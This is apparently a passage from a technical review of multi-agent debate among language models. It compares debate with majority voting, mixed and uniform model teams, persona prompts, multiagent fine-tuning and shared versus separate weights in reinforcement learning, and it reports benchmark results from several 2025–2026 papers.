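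### A vote among the same models

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) most directly tests whether different models benefit from talking to each other. It used 23 open models from eleven developers, ranging from 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Ferreira and colleagues cite *ReConcile* (2023) and *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) as examples of earlier papers that reported debate works better with different models. They say this literature had not compared debate in mixed teams of varying strength with votes among the same members.

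They found no overall advantage for debate among copies of the same model. Three agents debating for three rounds produce nine answers, so they compared debate with a vote among nine independent answers from that model. Across four tests, debate averaged 84.4% and the vote 84.8%, compared with 80.4% for a single answer. The two methods generated about the same amount of text, but debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total because agents reread each other's answers. Li and colleagues' results are slightly more favorable to debate. On their text tests, standard debate with six answers beat a vote among five by 0.5 to 1.3 points for four of five models, and lost by 0.2 points for the fifth.

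The control for each mixed team was a vote among independent answers from the same models in the same proportions. For example, the control for a team with three models used three answers from each model. The table gives the results with 95% confidence intervals.

| Mixed team | Number of teams | Debate (%) | Vote (%) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models | 80 | 88.4 | 89.4 | −1.04 (−1.61 to −0.52) |
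| Two models, stronger one twice | 15 | 83.0 | 85.7 | −2.68 (−5.33 to −0.65) |
| Two models, weaker one twice | 15 | 79.8 | 81.4 | −1.63 (−4.62 to +1.02) |
| Four models, strongest one twice | 20 | 91.9 | 91.8 | +0.04 (−0.39 to +0.50) |
| Four models, weakest one twice | 20 | 90.5 | 90.0 | +0.56 (−0.34 to +1.41) |

The three-model teams did slightly worse after debating than after simply voting, and the deficit was almost the same on a second set of questions, at 0.93 points. Four-model teams did about equally well with either method. This could mean that debate needs more variety to work, but those teams also had five agents instead of three and scored above 90%, which left less room for a difference in either direction. The only significant advantage of debate over voting was 2.8 points on MMLU, in four-model teams that included the weakest model twice.

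Two other findings from the study seem to favour mixing. When most of a team's members first gave the same wrong answer, debate overturned that majority 63.7% of the time in mixed teams and 42.9% of the time in uniform ones. On knowledge questions, weak and middling mixed teams also beat their best member's single answer by at least ten points in 19 cases.

The vote matched or exceeded both benefits. In those 19 cases, debate improved on the best member by an average of 13.5 points, and the vote improved on it by 16.4. Debate can correct a wrong majority, but it can also lead a team to abandon a correct one, and nine independent answers are often enough to avoid a wrong majority. The best member's single answer is also a weak baseline, since nine answers from that member would have done better than one on many questions.

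Mixing models can still help when they only vote, as the AIME results in *LLMs as a Jury* showed. Overall, though, Ferreira and colleagues found that a team's accuracy mostly reflected the strength of its members. Teams of three strong models averaged 93.7%, three middling models 87.0% and three weak ones 75.6%. Adding more model families didn't help once the researchers accounted for strength.

Ferreira and colleagues also found an error that could affect other studies. A debate's transcript grows with every round, and some reasoning models write tens of thousands of tokens per answer. When the transcript filled the space available for a prompt, agents returned empty answers, which the scoring program marked wrong. This made debate look 1.84 points worse than voting among copies. Rerunning the affected debates with more space reduced the deficit to 0.06 points.

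### Different prompts for the same model

Giving copies of one model different personas takes even fewer resources than using different models. Ferreira and colleagues wrote 50 unusual personas, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and tested teams of three. They measured how different a team's personas were by turning each persona into a vector of the model's internal values and calculating the volume that the three vectors span. Vectors for similar personas point in nearly the same direction, so they span a small volume. For each of the 23 models, they tested eleven teams, ranging from the most alike to the most different.

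The most similar personas did the most harm, so variety was not the problem. Compared with a debate without personas, three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on school mathematics, 4.2 on MMLU and 7.3 on commonsense questions. Using the most different personas instead recovered 2.9 points on MMLU and little or nothing on some of the other tests. Playing a role seems to lower accuracy in itself, and variety only partly offsets the loss. The loss was smaller for stronger models, so it may matter less for frontier systems than for the small models in this study.

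Random sampling is another source of variety, but it made almost no difference. Ferreira and colleagues compared votes among answers sampled at the same temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's choices are) with votes among answers sampled at a range of temperatures. Accuracy differed by less than half a point. Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the temperature for every agent from 0.4 to 0.7. The agents' first answers varied more, but on GSM-Hard they became more likely to adopt the most common answer from the previous round.

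Li and colleagues assigned different reasoning methods to copies of the same model, with mixed results. With Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy on the text tests fell from 53.9% in standard debate to 42.6%. On image tests, assigning different methods often helped, and accuracy with InternVL3-14B rose from 52.6% to 54.8%. Li and colleagues suggest that images contain more information for different approaches to pick up. The text methods included writing programs, which a small model may do badly, so part of the loss could come from the particular methods and not from their variety.

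### Two fine-tunes of one base model

Personas change only the prompt, and the mixed teams above usually combine different base models. Ferreira and colleagues list fine-tuned styles among the differences they did not test. The closest existing test is by Liu and colleagues, who include a team of two models fine-tuned from the same base model, Qwen3-4B-Base.

One fine-tune learned only to solve mathematics problems alone. Its training method, DAPO, is a variant of GRPO, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The other learned through Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning (SDRL), which adds practice at resolving disagreements:

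1. The model writes eight solutions to a problem, and the trainer scores them against the known answer.
2. The trainer selects two of the solutions. In one version of SDRL, it picks them at random. In the other, it picks one with the most common answer and one with the second most common.
3. A new prompt presents one solution as the model's own earlier answer and the other as another agent's. It asks the model to find where they conflict, criticise the reasoning and give a final answer.
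4. The model writes eight replies, which the trainer also scores for correctness.
5. One update uses both the original solutions and the replies.

The KL coefficient was zero for both fine-tunes, so no penalty kept either of them close to the base model. SDRL trains one model, which is shown only its own solutions during training. Any mixing of models happens afterwards, when Liu and colleagues form teams of five agents that debate for one round. The table gives the average over four mathematics tests: MATH-500, one year of the AMC contest and two years of AIME. In the table, "SDRL" means the version that selects the two most common answers, unless the row says "random".

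| Team of five agents | Vote before debate (%) | Vote after debate (%) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 SDRL, 4B | 54.2 | 57.7 | 3.5 |
| **3 SDRL + 2 DAPO, 4B** | **54.0** | **56.9** | **2.9** |
| 5 SDRL random, 4B | 53.7 | 55.6 | 1.9 |
| 3 SDRL 4B + 2 SDRL 3B | 50.4 | 55.4 | 5.0 |
| 2 SDRL + 1 SDRL random, 4B; 1 SDRL + 1 SDRL random, 3B | 49.8 | 54.7 | 4.9 |
| 5 DAPO, 4B | 52.8 | 52.9 | 0.1 |
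| 3 DAPO 4B + 2 DAPO 3B | 49.9 | 52.4 | 2.5 |
| 5 SDRL, 3B | 34.1 | 35.8 | 1.7 |
| 5 DAPO, 3B | 32.8 | 33.6 | 0.8 |

The 3B models come from a different base, Qwen2.5-3B. The best mixed team, in bold, combined the two fine-tunes of the 4B base and reached 56.9%. That team beat the five DAPO agents by 4.0 points, but five copies of the SDRL model reached 57.7%. Replacing two SDRL agents with DAPO agents lowered the score slightly, so the improvement over DAPO came from including agents with debate practice rather than from mixing models.

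The 0.8-point difference between the SDRL team and the mixed team is too small to show that mixing does harm. Each AIME test has 30 problems, so one problem changes the score on that test by 3.3 points and the average of all four tests by about 0.8. The mixed team scored 1.8 points higher on AMC and 0.1 higher on MATH-500, but 3.2 and 2.2 points lower on the two AIME tests.

If each agent contributed the accuracy of a team made up entirely of its own type, three SDRL agents and two DAPO agents would average 55.8%. The mixed team scored 1.1 points higher. The DAPO agents may have benefited from better-trained partners, or this difference too may be due to chance.

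The gain from debate can be misleading, because teams that combined 4B and 3B models gained more than uniform 4B teams but still finished behind them. With SDRL training, the mixed team improved by 5.0 points during the debate, more than any other team in the table. Its first vote was only 50.4% because two of its members were much weaker. The debate made up most of this deficit, but the team still finished 2.3 points below the uniform 4B team. Among the DAPO teams, the mixed one gained 2.5 points to reach 52.4%, while the uniform 4B team gained almost nothing and finished at 52.9%.

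These results show that a strong team can include weak members with little loss in score. A uniform team of 3B DAPO models scored only 33.6%, yet replacing two of the five 4B agents with these models lowered the 4B team's score by half a point. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with different base models, where mixed teams scored close to the best uniform team despite including much weaker models.

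Debate training, by contrast, raised the score of the uniform 4B team by 4.8 points and that of the team combining 4B and 3B models by 3.0. After training, agents changed wrong answers to right ones 9.4% of the time, up from 5.3%, and right answers to wrong ones 2.2% of the time, down from 3.3%. SDRL uses more computation than DAPO for the same number of steps, but SDRL with 125 steps still reached 55.8%, compared with 52.9% for DAPO with 200. In terms of the martingale model, the agents had become better at judging arguments, and they learned this entirely from their own solutions.

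Liu and colleagues did not compare the mixed team with a vote among the same number of answers. Their results for single models suggest that such a vote would be hard to beat. A vote among answers from one SDRL model averaged 60.2%, more than any debating team of 4B models, but it used 32 answers per problem on three of the tests, while five agents produce only ten in a debate with one round.

The two fine-tunes were also an unpromising pair for testing diversity. Both trained on the same mathematics problems with the same reward for correctness, and they differed mainly in that one had also trained by debating. Their knowledge was therefore unlikely to differ much, and one was simply better at the task.

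## What happens when copies of one model are each fine-tuned on their own answers?

Copies of one model might diverge more than the two Qwen3-4B fine-tunes did if each copy learned only from its own answers. Subramaniam, Du and colleagues tried this with six copies at a time in *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025). Their groups kept improving over five rounds of fine-tuning, while a single model that learned from debates in a similar way peaked after one round. The paper attributes this to the copies' diversity, but its ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) suggest that much of the benefit came from training some copies to fix wrong answers.

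### How the method works

The method needs a set of questions but no answer key. One round goes like this:

1. The trainer makes six copies of the base model. Three are generators, which write first answers, and three are critics, which revise them.
2. Each generator answers the question.
3. Each critic reads the answer of the generator it is paired with and a summary of the other answers, then writes a new answer.
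4. The majority answer among the critics becomes the label for that question.
5. Each generator trains on those of its own answers that match the label.
6. Each critic trains on those of its own exchanges that end with the label.
7. The fine-tuned copies debate the questions again to produce data for the next round.

Suppose the correct answer is 24, the generators answer 24, 24 and 18, and all three critics settle on 24. The first two generators each add their solution to their own training set, and the third adds nothing. If the critics had settled on 18, only the third generator would have added its solution, and it would have been trained on a wrong answer.

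Each critic has two datasets. One contains exchanges that began with a wrong answer, judged against the majority answer, and ended with the right one. The other contains exchanges that were right throughout. The third generator's exchange with its critic would go into that critic's first dataset, and the other two exchanges would go into their critics' second datasets. The mixing weight w is the share of a critic's training data that comes from the first dataset, and the remaining 1 − w comes from the second. A critic trained only on corrections might learn to change every answer, while one trained without any might learn to repeat whatever it reads.

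The copies are trained by supervised fine-tuning, with no judge, no reward for winning and no KL penalty to hold them near the base model. Unlike the critic in a proposer-critic game, the critics here imitate successful revisions and are not rewarded for finding fault with a correct answer.

The three generators start as the same policy, so their first training sets differ only through random sampling. Any specialisation has to develop from those chance differences.

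### Results after one round and after five

Subramaniam and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Phi-3 (4 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and LLaMA-3 (8 billion). They fine-tuned on 500 questions and tested on 500 others, with three agents and two rounds of debate. The hardest of their main tests used problems from the three easiest of the five levels in MATH, a collection of competition problems. The table gives the results after one round of fine-tuning.

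| Accuracy on MATH (%) | GPT-3.5 | Phi-3 | Mistral | LLaMA-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 46.8 | 45.6 | 16.6 | 46.8 |
| Vote among three answers | 51.4 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 47.2 |
| Vote after fine-tuning one model on majority answers | 53.4 | 48.6 | 18.9 | 52.2 |
| Debate without fine-tuning | 55.7 | 53.4 | 18.2 | 51.6 |
| Multiagent fine-tuning | 60.6 | 58.8 | 22.5 | 57.4 |

The fairest of these baselines is debate without fine-tuning, which uses the same number of agents and rounds. Multiagent fine-tuning beat it by 4.3 to 5.8 points. The standard errors are about 2 points, so no single gap is decisive, but multiagent fine-tuning scored higher in all four comparisons. Most of these standard errors are the size expected from testing one trained group on 500 questions. They don't include the variation from training the group again.

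Fine-tuning still outperformed debate alone when Subramaniam and colleagues changed the set-up. With five agents, GPT-3.5 scored 62.8% after fine-tuning and 58.2% with debate alone. LLaMA-3 scored 34.2% against 29.8% on problems from all five levels of MATH, and 68.8% against 65.8% on MMLU.

Mistral's improvement is puzzling because, before fine-tuning, its debates reached the right answer on only 18.2% of the test problems. If the training problems were about as hard, about four in five of its labels were wrong. Correct answers probably made up more than a fifth of the training data, because agents tend to agree more often when they are right. But the copies must still have imitated many wrong solutions, and they may have partly learned how to lay out and finish an answer.

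Subramaniam and colleagues then ran five rounds on the same 500 questions. Phi-3 rose from 58.8% after the first round to 66.0% after the fifth, and Mistral from 22.5% to 28.2%. The single fine-tuned model levelled off after one round and then got worse. The researchers suggest that it overfitted to a small range of responses.

Other researchers have seen models narrow in this way. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports that earlier studies found self-training to damage diversity and exploration, among other things. In experiments with board games, *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning made models more accurate but often concentrated their choices too early and more than the gain in accuracy required. Training on several equally good moves for each position partly prevented this. A developer may therefore be able to preserve some variety without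 keeping several models, by training one model on more than one good answer to each question.

### How different did the copies become?

Subramaniam and colleagues mainly measure diversity with a cross-likelihood, the negative logarithm of the probability that one critic assigns to responses written by other critics. It goes up as those responses become less probable under that critic. The measure rose from round to round for the separately trained critics and stayed above the value for the single fine-tuned model.

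If p is the policy that wrote the responses and q is the policy that scores them, the average value of this measure splits into two parts:

average of −log q = entropy of p + KL(p‖q)

For copies of a single model, p and q are equal, so the KL divergence is zero and only the entropy remains. The measure then shows how varied that model's outputs are. With several models, the measure also includes how far apart they have moved.

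Suppose a problem can be solved by algebra or by a diagram, and a model uses each half the time. The average negative log-likelihood the model assigns to its own choice of method is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If training shifts the model to algebra 90% of the time, this value falls to 0.33. If training instead shifts one copy to 90% algebra and another to 90% diagrams, the average negative log-likelihood each copy assigns to the other's choices is 2.08. Each copy is as predictable as the single trained model, but the two favor different methods, so the value measured between copies can rise even as every copy becomes more predictable.

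A second measure compares the text of the responses. A separate language model, the T5-3B encoder, turns each response into a vector, and the dissimilarity of two responses is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Over the five rounds, dissimilarity stayed roughly level for the separately trained copies and fell sharply for the single model. The measure includes only responses that reached the majority answer, so it reflects different wording or reasoning behind the same answer. Subramaniam and colleagues measured disagreement about the answers separately, as the share of agents outside the majority. That share also held steady for the separate copies and dropped for the single model.

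Across training rounds, groups with more dissimilar responses were also more accurate. But there were only a handful of rounds, and anything else that improved with training would also correlate with accuracy. For example, the critics might have become better at correcting errors while their styles happened to drift apart. Raising the single fine-tuned model's sampling temperature to 2 did not make it as accurate as the separate copies. Random variety apparently doesn't provide the same benefit as separate copies, though a temperature that high can also make answers worse.

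### Why specialists need a good critic

Subramaniam and colleagues offer a small mathematical model to explain how copies of one model could specialise. Each copy starts with a skill of about one third in each of three topics. In every round, it trains on the questions it gets right, so it trains most on its best topic. The update multiplies each skill by 1 plus that skill's share of the total, then rescales the three skills so they add up to 1 again.

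If a copy happens to start with skills of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, the multiplied values are 0.56, 0.39 and 0.39, which rescale to 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29. After five rounds, the best skill has grown to 0.56 and the others have fallen to 0.22, so the copy now specialises in the skill where it had a small lead.

The rescaling represents limited capacity and prevents a copy's average skill from rising, so any benefit has to come from combining specialists in different topics. But if three copies each pick one of three topics at random, the chance that they all pick different ones is only 6 in 27, or 22%.

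Voting is also a poor way to use specialists. If each of three copies has mastered one topic and forgotten the others, two of them are wrong on every question. The specialist loses the vote if the other two make the same mistake, and there is no majority if all three answers differ. The method therefore needs another way to recognise that the specialist is right. The mathematical model also differs from the actual method in how copies are trained. In the model they train on correct answers, but in the actual method they train on answers that match the majority, so an outvoted specialist learns nothing from its correct answer.

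### What the ablations show

The ablations are consistent with this explanation. In the next table, "one fine-tuned model" means that Subramaniam and colleagues trained a single model on debate data and then had copies of it debate each other. All fine-tuned groups had one round of training.

| Accuracy on MATH (%) | GPT-3.5 | Phi-3 | Mistral | LLaMA-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate without fine-tuning | 55.7 | 53.4 | 18.2 | 51.6 |
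| One fine-tuned model | 56.8 | 56.8 | 19.2 | 52.4 |
| Separate generators, no trained critics | 50.8 | 56.6 | 19.0 | 50.5 |
| Separate generators and critics, no summaries | 51.7 | 55.0 | 20.2 | 51.6 |
| Full method | 60.6 | 58.8 | 22.5 | 57.4 |

Without trained critics, the separately tuned generators scored lower on the hardest test than copies of one fine-tuned model. This held for all four base models, although only the 6-point gap for GPT-3.5 is clearly larger than the standard errors. On average, they also scored half a point lower than agents with no fine-tuning. Across all three tests, including the easier arithmetic and school word problems, the separate generators beat the single model in 4 of 12 comparisons, and never by as much as a point.

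Training each copy on different data was not enough to beat the single fine-tuned model. The full method, which also trained some copies as critics, beat it by 3.5 points on average. The critic role plausibly mattered more than the diversity, because only the critics were trained to turn wrong answers into right ones.

This comparison may understate how useful separate fine-tuning is, for two reasons. Generators train only on first answers, so a group without critics has to revise its answers using models that were not trained to revise. The single model may also have had more training data, since it could train on every agent's matching answers, while each generator trained only on its own.

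The ablations also don't test a group made of one generator and one critic, each copied three times. That group would have trained roles but identical copies within each role, so it would separate the effect of roles from the effect of diversity. The five-round runs don't separate them either, because they compare the full method with a single model, which changes both at once. Diversity might matter little in the first round and more by the fifth, when a single model's answers have had time to become less varied.

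The summaries mattered almost as much as the critics. Giving the agents each other's full responses instead of summaries lowered the score by 5.2 points on average, while removing the critics lowered it by 5.6. Without summaries, a group of separately fine-tuned agents did no better overall than copies of the single fine-tuned model with summaries. How the agents share information can apparently matter as much as how the developer trains them.

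Subramaniam and colleagues also tried giving copies of LLaMA-3 different identities through the prompt alone, using labels such as GEN1 or CRIT1 and a description of each copy's task. These copies scored 50.8%, about the same as the 51.6% for ordinary debate and well below the 57.4% for the full method. They conclude that fine-tuning unlocks the skills of solving and critiquing, which implies that the labelled copies were not fine-tuned. If so, the comparison shows that training works better than prompting, but it gives little evidence on whether six sets of weights work better than one set trained in both roles.

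Training and running six sets of weights takes a lot of compute, which Subramaniam and colleagues name as the method's main limitation. They fine-tuned every weight of the open models and used four high-end GPUs for a typical experiment. They suggest sharing weights between the copies or distilling the debate into one model.

### A later test of roles and diversity

Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing comparison in *MADA-RL*. They kept the design of three generators and three critics but gave each one its own small adapter on a shared base, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. They also trained with reinforcement learning instead of imitation, and used the correct answer instead of the majority answer as the label. Each generator trained on its own 7,500 mathematics problems, and so did each critic.

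A critic's reward is highest when it solves a problem that the generators got wrong. It earns 2 points for a correct answer, plus or minus a small adjustment for length, and the trainer subtracts twice the share of generators that were right. If no generator solved the problem, a correct critic scores +2 and a wrong one scores 0. If every generator solved it, a correct critic scores 0 and a wrong one scores −2.

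Pulici and colleagues tested several groups in the same two-round debate on five mathematics benchmarks, with ten random seeds for each group.

| Models in the six places | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Copies of the base model | 39.9 |
| Copies of one retrained model | 41.3 |
| One generator and one critic, each used three times | 41.3 |
| Three different generators and three different critics | 41.9 |

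Replacing the three different generators and three different critics with copies of one generator and one critic lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.5 to a gain of 0.3. Most of the 2.0-point improvement over the base model therefore remained without any diversity within the roles. Pulici and colleagues call diversity "plausibly helpful but unconfirmed". The copied generator and critic had each been trained on only a third of the problems covered by the three different ones together, which could explain some of the drop.

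This result is weaker evidence for roles over diversity than it first appears, because the group in the second row of the table had neither and did just as well as the group with trained roles. It was also statistically indistinguishable from the full group. It consisted of copies of one model that Pulici and colleagues retrained with an adapter, following another team's recipe (STILL-3). The comparison is loose because this group's training data, method and adapter size were different, but ordinary fine-tuning of a single model is clearly a strong alternative.

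The trained critics corrected the generators' consensus on 19.6% of questions, a modest improvement over the 18.5% for untrained copies in the same role. Pulici and colleagues averaged the accuracy of the three critics' final answers rather than taking a vote, so these figures would not show any benefit from diverse critics whose errors cancel out in a vote.

### Distilling the debate into one model

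A developer can also use the debates to train a single model. In *Debate, Train, Evolve*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) had three agents debate a question and then used GRPO to train one model towards the group's answer. A response earned 2 points for matching that answer and up to half a point each for correct formatting and brevity. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.02 kept the model close to its base.

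After one round of training, six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters improved by an average of 8.9 points on GSM-Plus, a harder version of the GSM8K school word problems. Their single answers also scored 2.4 points higher than their three-agent debates had before training. Results on other benchmarks were less consistent. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, lost 2.4 points on GSM8K.

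A second round brought almost no further improvement. The larger models gained at most 0.8 points and more often lost between 0.4 and 1.4, and the smallest lost 2.8 of the 13.9 points it had gained on GSM-Plus. This resembles the plateau that Subramaniam and colleagues found for their single model, but Srivastava and colleagues explain it differently. They found that small models forgot more when they changed more in one round. For the smallest Qwen model, the KL divergence between successive versions was 0.37 at a sampling temperature of 1.0, 0.19 at 0.4 and 0.11 at 0, and the model forgot less at the lower temperatures.

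Lowering the temperature helped with the second-round decline, but it should have made the decline worse if a shortage of variety were the cause. A single model can therefore stall because it moves too far from what it had already learned, and adding more models would not obviously fix that. This evidence comes from one small model and one extra round, so it doesn't rule out a shortage of variety over longer runs.

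The training method may matter more than the number of models. Srivastava and colleagues also trained on the debate answers by imitation, as Subramaniam and colleagues had. On GSM-Plus, imitation raised the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 42.0% to 47.3%, while GRPO raised it to 55.9%. For the 3-billion-parameter model, imitation lowered accuracy from 61.8% to 58.3%, while GRPO raised it to 69.5%. The single model that peaked early in *Multiagent Finetuning* was trained by imitation, so it may have been a weak baseline for judging the group.

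Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, reached a similar conclusion with a method they call Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment. Three copies of a model debate for two rounds, and the trainer sorts their final responses into those that agree with the majority and those that don't. In a sample of 742 problems, 68.0% of the majority responses were correct, compared with 28.1% of the minority ones.

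The table compares four ways of learning from these responses by the accuracy of the group's vote after debate. Imitation copies the majority responses. GRPO rewards new answers that match the majority. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the majority response relative to the minority response in each pair, and KTO does much the same without pairs.

| Accuracy on MATH (%) | Before training | Imitation | GRPO | KTO | DPO |
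|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B | 32.4 | 37.1 | 39.0 | 46.5 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3B | 37.8 | 35.3 | 48.3 | 52.9 | 51.9 |
| Phi 4B | 44.4 | 45.5 | 49.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama 8B | 32.8 | 34.1 | 45.9 | 53.9 | 59.7 |

The imitation results from Samanta and colleagues come close to repeating the experiment with separate generators and no trained critics. Each copy learned only from its own responses that matched the majority, though it wrote these final responses after reading the other agents' work. Across three datasets and four models, separate imitation again did little in eleven of the twelve cases, where the average change in accuracy was less than 0.1 points. In the remaining case, accuracy rose by 18.5 points.

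KTO and DPO did much better, even though they trained every copy on the same pooled responses from all three. Training on losing responses as well as winning ones seems to have helped more than giving each copy its own data. Some of the improvement came from producing fewer unreadable answers. Samanta and colleagues limited responses to 256 tokens, and their untrained models often reached the limit before finishing. With Qwen on school word problems, training reduced the share of unreadable answers from 13.8% to 0.6%. They report that the gains persisted when they removed the limit.

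These copies also kept improving after the first round. Samanta and colleagues ran three rounds and measured individual and group accuracy for four models on two datasets. In 23 of 24 cases the best score came in the second or third round, usually 1 to 3 points above the round before. Phi's group accuracy on MATH, for instance, rose from 44.4% to 55.0% in the first round, then to 55.8% and 57.4%. None of the copies specialised as a generator or a critic. Their method lets a developer either restart all the copies from the best one after each round or let them diverge, and these results don't show which works better.

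## Do separate models learn more than one model that plays every role?

Separate weights seem to help a little under reinforcement learning, but the evidence is limited. In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained the same two-agent teams with one model playing both roles and again with a separate copy for each role. Averaged over nine tests, the separate copies scored 0.4 percentage points higher with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 2.2 points higher with an 8-billion-parameter one. Scores depended much more on whether the agents trained together and on which outputs the trainer compared when scoring them.

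Unlike the copies in *Multiagent Finetuning*, which imitated successful answers, players that learn from rewards also learn from their failures.

### What sharing does to an update

When one model plays every role, the trainer adds up the updates from all the roles and applies the sum to one set of weights, whereas separate models are each updated only from their own role.

As a toy example, suppose a model's tendency to do something, such as double-check a calculation, is the sum of two numbers. One applies in every role, and the other is specific to the role the model is prompted to play. Each role's update moves both numbers by 1 in the direction that role's reward favours. With separate weights, each player has its own copy of both numbers.

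| Change in the tendency | One set of weights | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| Both roles gain from it | +3 in each role | +2 in each role |
| The critic gains, the proposer loses | +1 critic, −1 proposer | +2 critic, −2 proposer |
| Only the critic gets feedback on it | +2 critic, +1 proposer | +2 critic, 0 proposer |

Sharing one model between roles speeds up learning when the roles need the same skill, and it can improve a role that never practised that skill. It slows learning when the roles need opposite behaviour, because their updates partly cancel in the parameter they share, though the model can still distinguish the roles by their prompts. Real networks don't separate general and role-specific weights this cleanly, so how much the updates cancel has to be measured.

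Sharing also gives each set of weights more data. *Compositional RL* (2026) explains why a separately trained player can't simply learn from its partner's half of the conversation. A reward-based update changes the probability of tokens that the policy itself chose. Applying it to another model's text would instead push the policy to imitate that model, so the trainer masks the partner's text. If both players write the same amount, each separate player learns from half as much text as a shared policy would in the same games.

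A shared policy may not learn equally from each of its roles, though. In *Compositional RL*, the loss averages over every token the policy wrote, so questions on which it wrote more text get more weight. In a shared policy trained this way, the role that writes more would presumably have more influence. If the critic writes three times as much as the proposer, three quarters of the tokens in each update come from the critic.

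### Why each role needs its own baseline

To get an advantage, the trainer subtracts an average, called the baseline, from a reward. If one model plays both sides of a game, averaging over both sides doesn't give a useful baseline.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained each model to play both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a three-card poker game) and a simple negotiation game. In tic-tac-toe, moving first is an advantage. Suppose the first player earns +0.4 on average and the second −0.4. The average over both players is zero, as it always is in a zero-sum game, so subtracting it from the rewards changes nothing. The first player still scores +1 for a win, even though a win was the likely result.

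With a separate baseline for each side, a first-player win scores +0.6 and a loss −1.4, while a second-player win scores +1.4 and a loss −0.6, so unexpected results now have the larger effect. Over an unlimited number of games, both kinds of baseline would give the same average update. In a batch of ordinary size, the pooled baseline adds noise because the first player's many wins reinforce whatever it happened to write.

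SPIRAL keeps a running average of reward for each role in each game and uses it as a baseline. Without these averages, the model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and it began to output only its moves. Its average score on reasoning benchmarks fell from 44% to 40%. With the averages, the reasoning stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the score rose from 40% to 47%. The paper puts the collapse in reasoning length within 100 updates in one place and after 200 in another. The training without these averages used no baseline at all, rather than one pooled over both roles, but in a zero-sum game a pooled baseline would be close to zero.

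Players with a common goal have a related problem, because a single team reward would reinforce both a coder's correct program and its partner's useless tests. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) therefore converts the team's reward into a separate signal for each role, based on its agent's contribution. Zhao and colleagues add a reward for each agent's own task to the team reward. In their coding teams, the team reward is the share of hidden tests that the program passes. The tester's own reward depends mostly on whether a known correct program passes the tests the tester wrote.

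GRPO is also hard to apply to conversations because it needs several outputs for the same prompt. By the second turn, the prompt contains everything the agents have already written, so if the trainer runs four complete conversations, it gets four different second-turn prompts with one output each and has no outputs it can compare. AT-GRPO, a method from Zhao and colleagues, samples four candidates from each agent at every turn, compares only those four with each other, and continues the conversation from the best one.

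### The direct comparison

In Zhao and colleagues' coding experiments, a coder and a tester revise their work until the program passes the tests or they run out of turns. In mathematics, one agent reasons in words and the other writes code, and they stop when their answers agree. For puzzles and route planning, one agent uses tools and the other checks the output and acts. All the agents start from the same Qwen3 model. The trainer either updates one policy on both agents' data or updates a separate policy for each agent on that agent's data.

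The table averages the paper's results over three tests in each domain.

| Average accuracy (%) | Puzzles and planning, 1.7B | Coding, 1.7B | Maths, 1.7B | Puzzles and planning, 8B | Coding, 8B | Maths, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team without training | 26.3 | 13.1 | 20.7 | 53.0 | 30.0 | 41.0 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 56.7 | 14.3 | 21.7 | 75.0 | 24.9 | 37.7 |
| AT-GRPO, shared weights | 68.3 | 14.4 | 24.3 | 96.2 | 31.4 | 47.3 |
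| AT-GRPO, separate weights | 69.2 | 16.8 | 22.3 | 97.7 | 32.6 | 51.2 |

Comparing the right outputs improved results more than separating the weights. With shared weights, switching from ordinary GRPO to AT-GRPO raised the average score across all nine tests by 4.8 points for the small model and 12.4 for the 8B model. Ordinary GRPO left the 8B model's coding and maths teams worse than they were before training, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to averaging over conversations that had already diverged.

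Separate weights won 12 of the 18 individual comparisons, lost four and tied two. The advantage was clearest in coding, where the two jobs are least alike. With the small model, separate weights added 2.4 points on average. (The paper's figure of 3.05 is the average gain on two of the three coding tests, leaving out APPS.)

Zhao and colleagues argue that sharing weights can be better in mathematics because the roles overlap, and an agent that writes code also benefits from practice at reasoning. The 1.7B model's results fit this explanation, with shared weights 2.1 points ahead. But with the 8B model, separate weights were 3.9 points ahead on the same tests with the same roles. Either the larger model benefits less from the other role's data, or both differences are mostly noise. Almost all of the advantage of separate weights at 8B comes from the two small AIME tests, and the 7-point lead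 on one of them is about two problems.

This comparison also included only teams whose agents shared a goal, so their updates should have conflicted less than those of a proposer and a critic, where one wins only if the other loses. If sharing weights hurts learning mainly because updates cancel out, separate weights could matter more in an adversarial game than they did here.

On a task that required a route across a 10-by-10 grid, the 1.7B team with separate weights succeeded 96% of the time. When Zhao and colleagues made each trained policy play the other's role, success fell to 6%, about the same as a single untrained agent. The policies had specialised, but the task didn't require specialised weights, because a shared policy with two prompts also reached 96%.

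The agents did need to train together. When Zhao and colleagues trained each one alone and then combined them, the team reached only 16%. Training the agents together made a much larger difference than storing them in separate weights, which had almost no effect on this task.

### What one shared model can learn

SPIRAL shows that one set of weights can improve at reasoning by playing games against itself. After 400 updates on the three games, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, though none of the benchmarks appeared in training. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model reached 39.7%.

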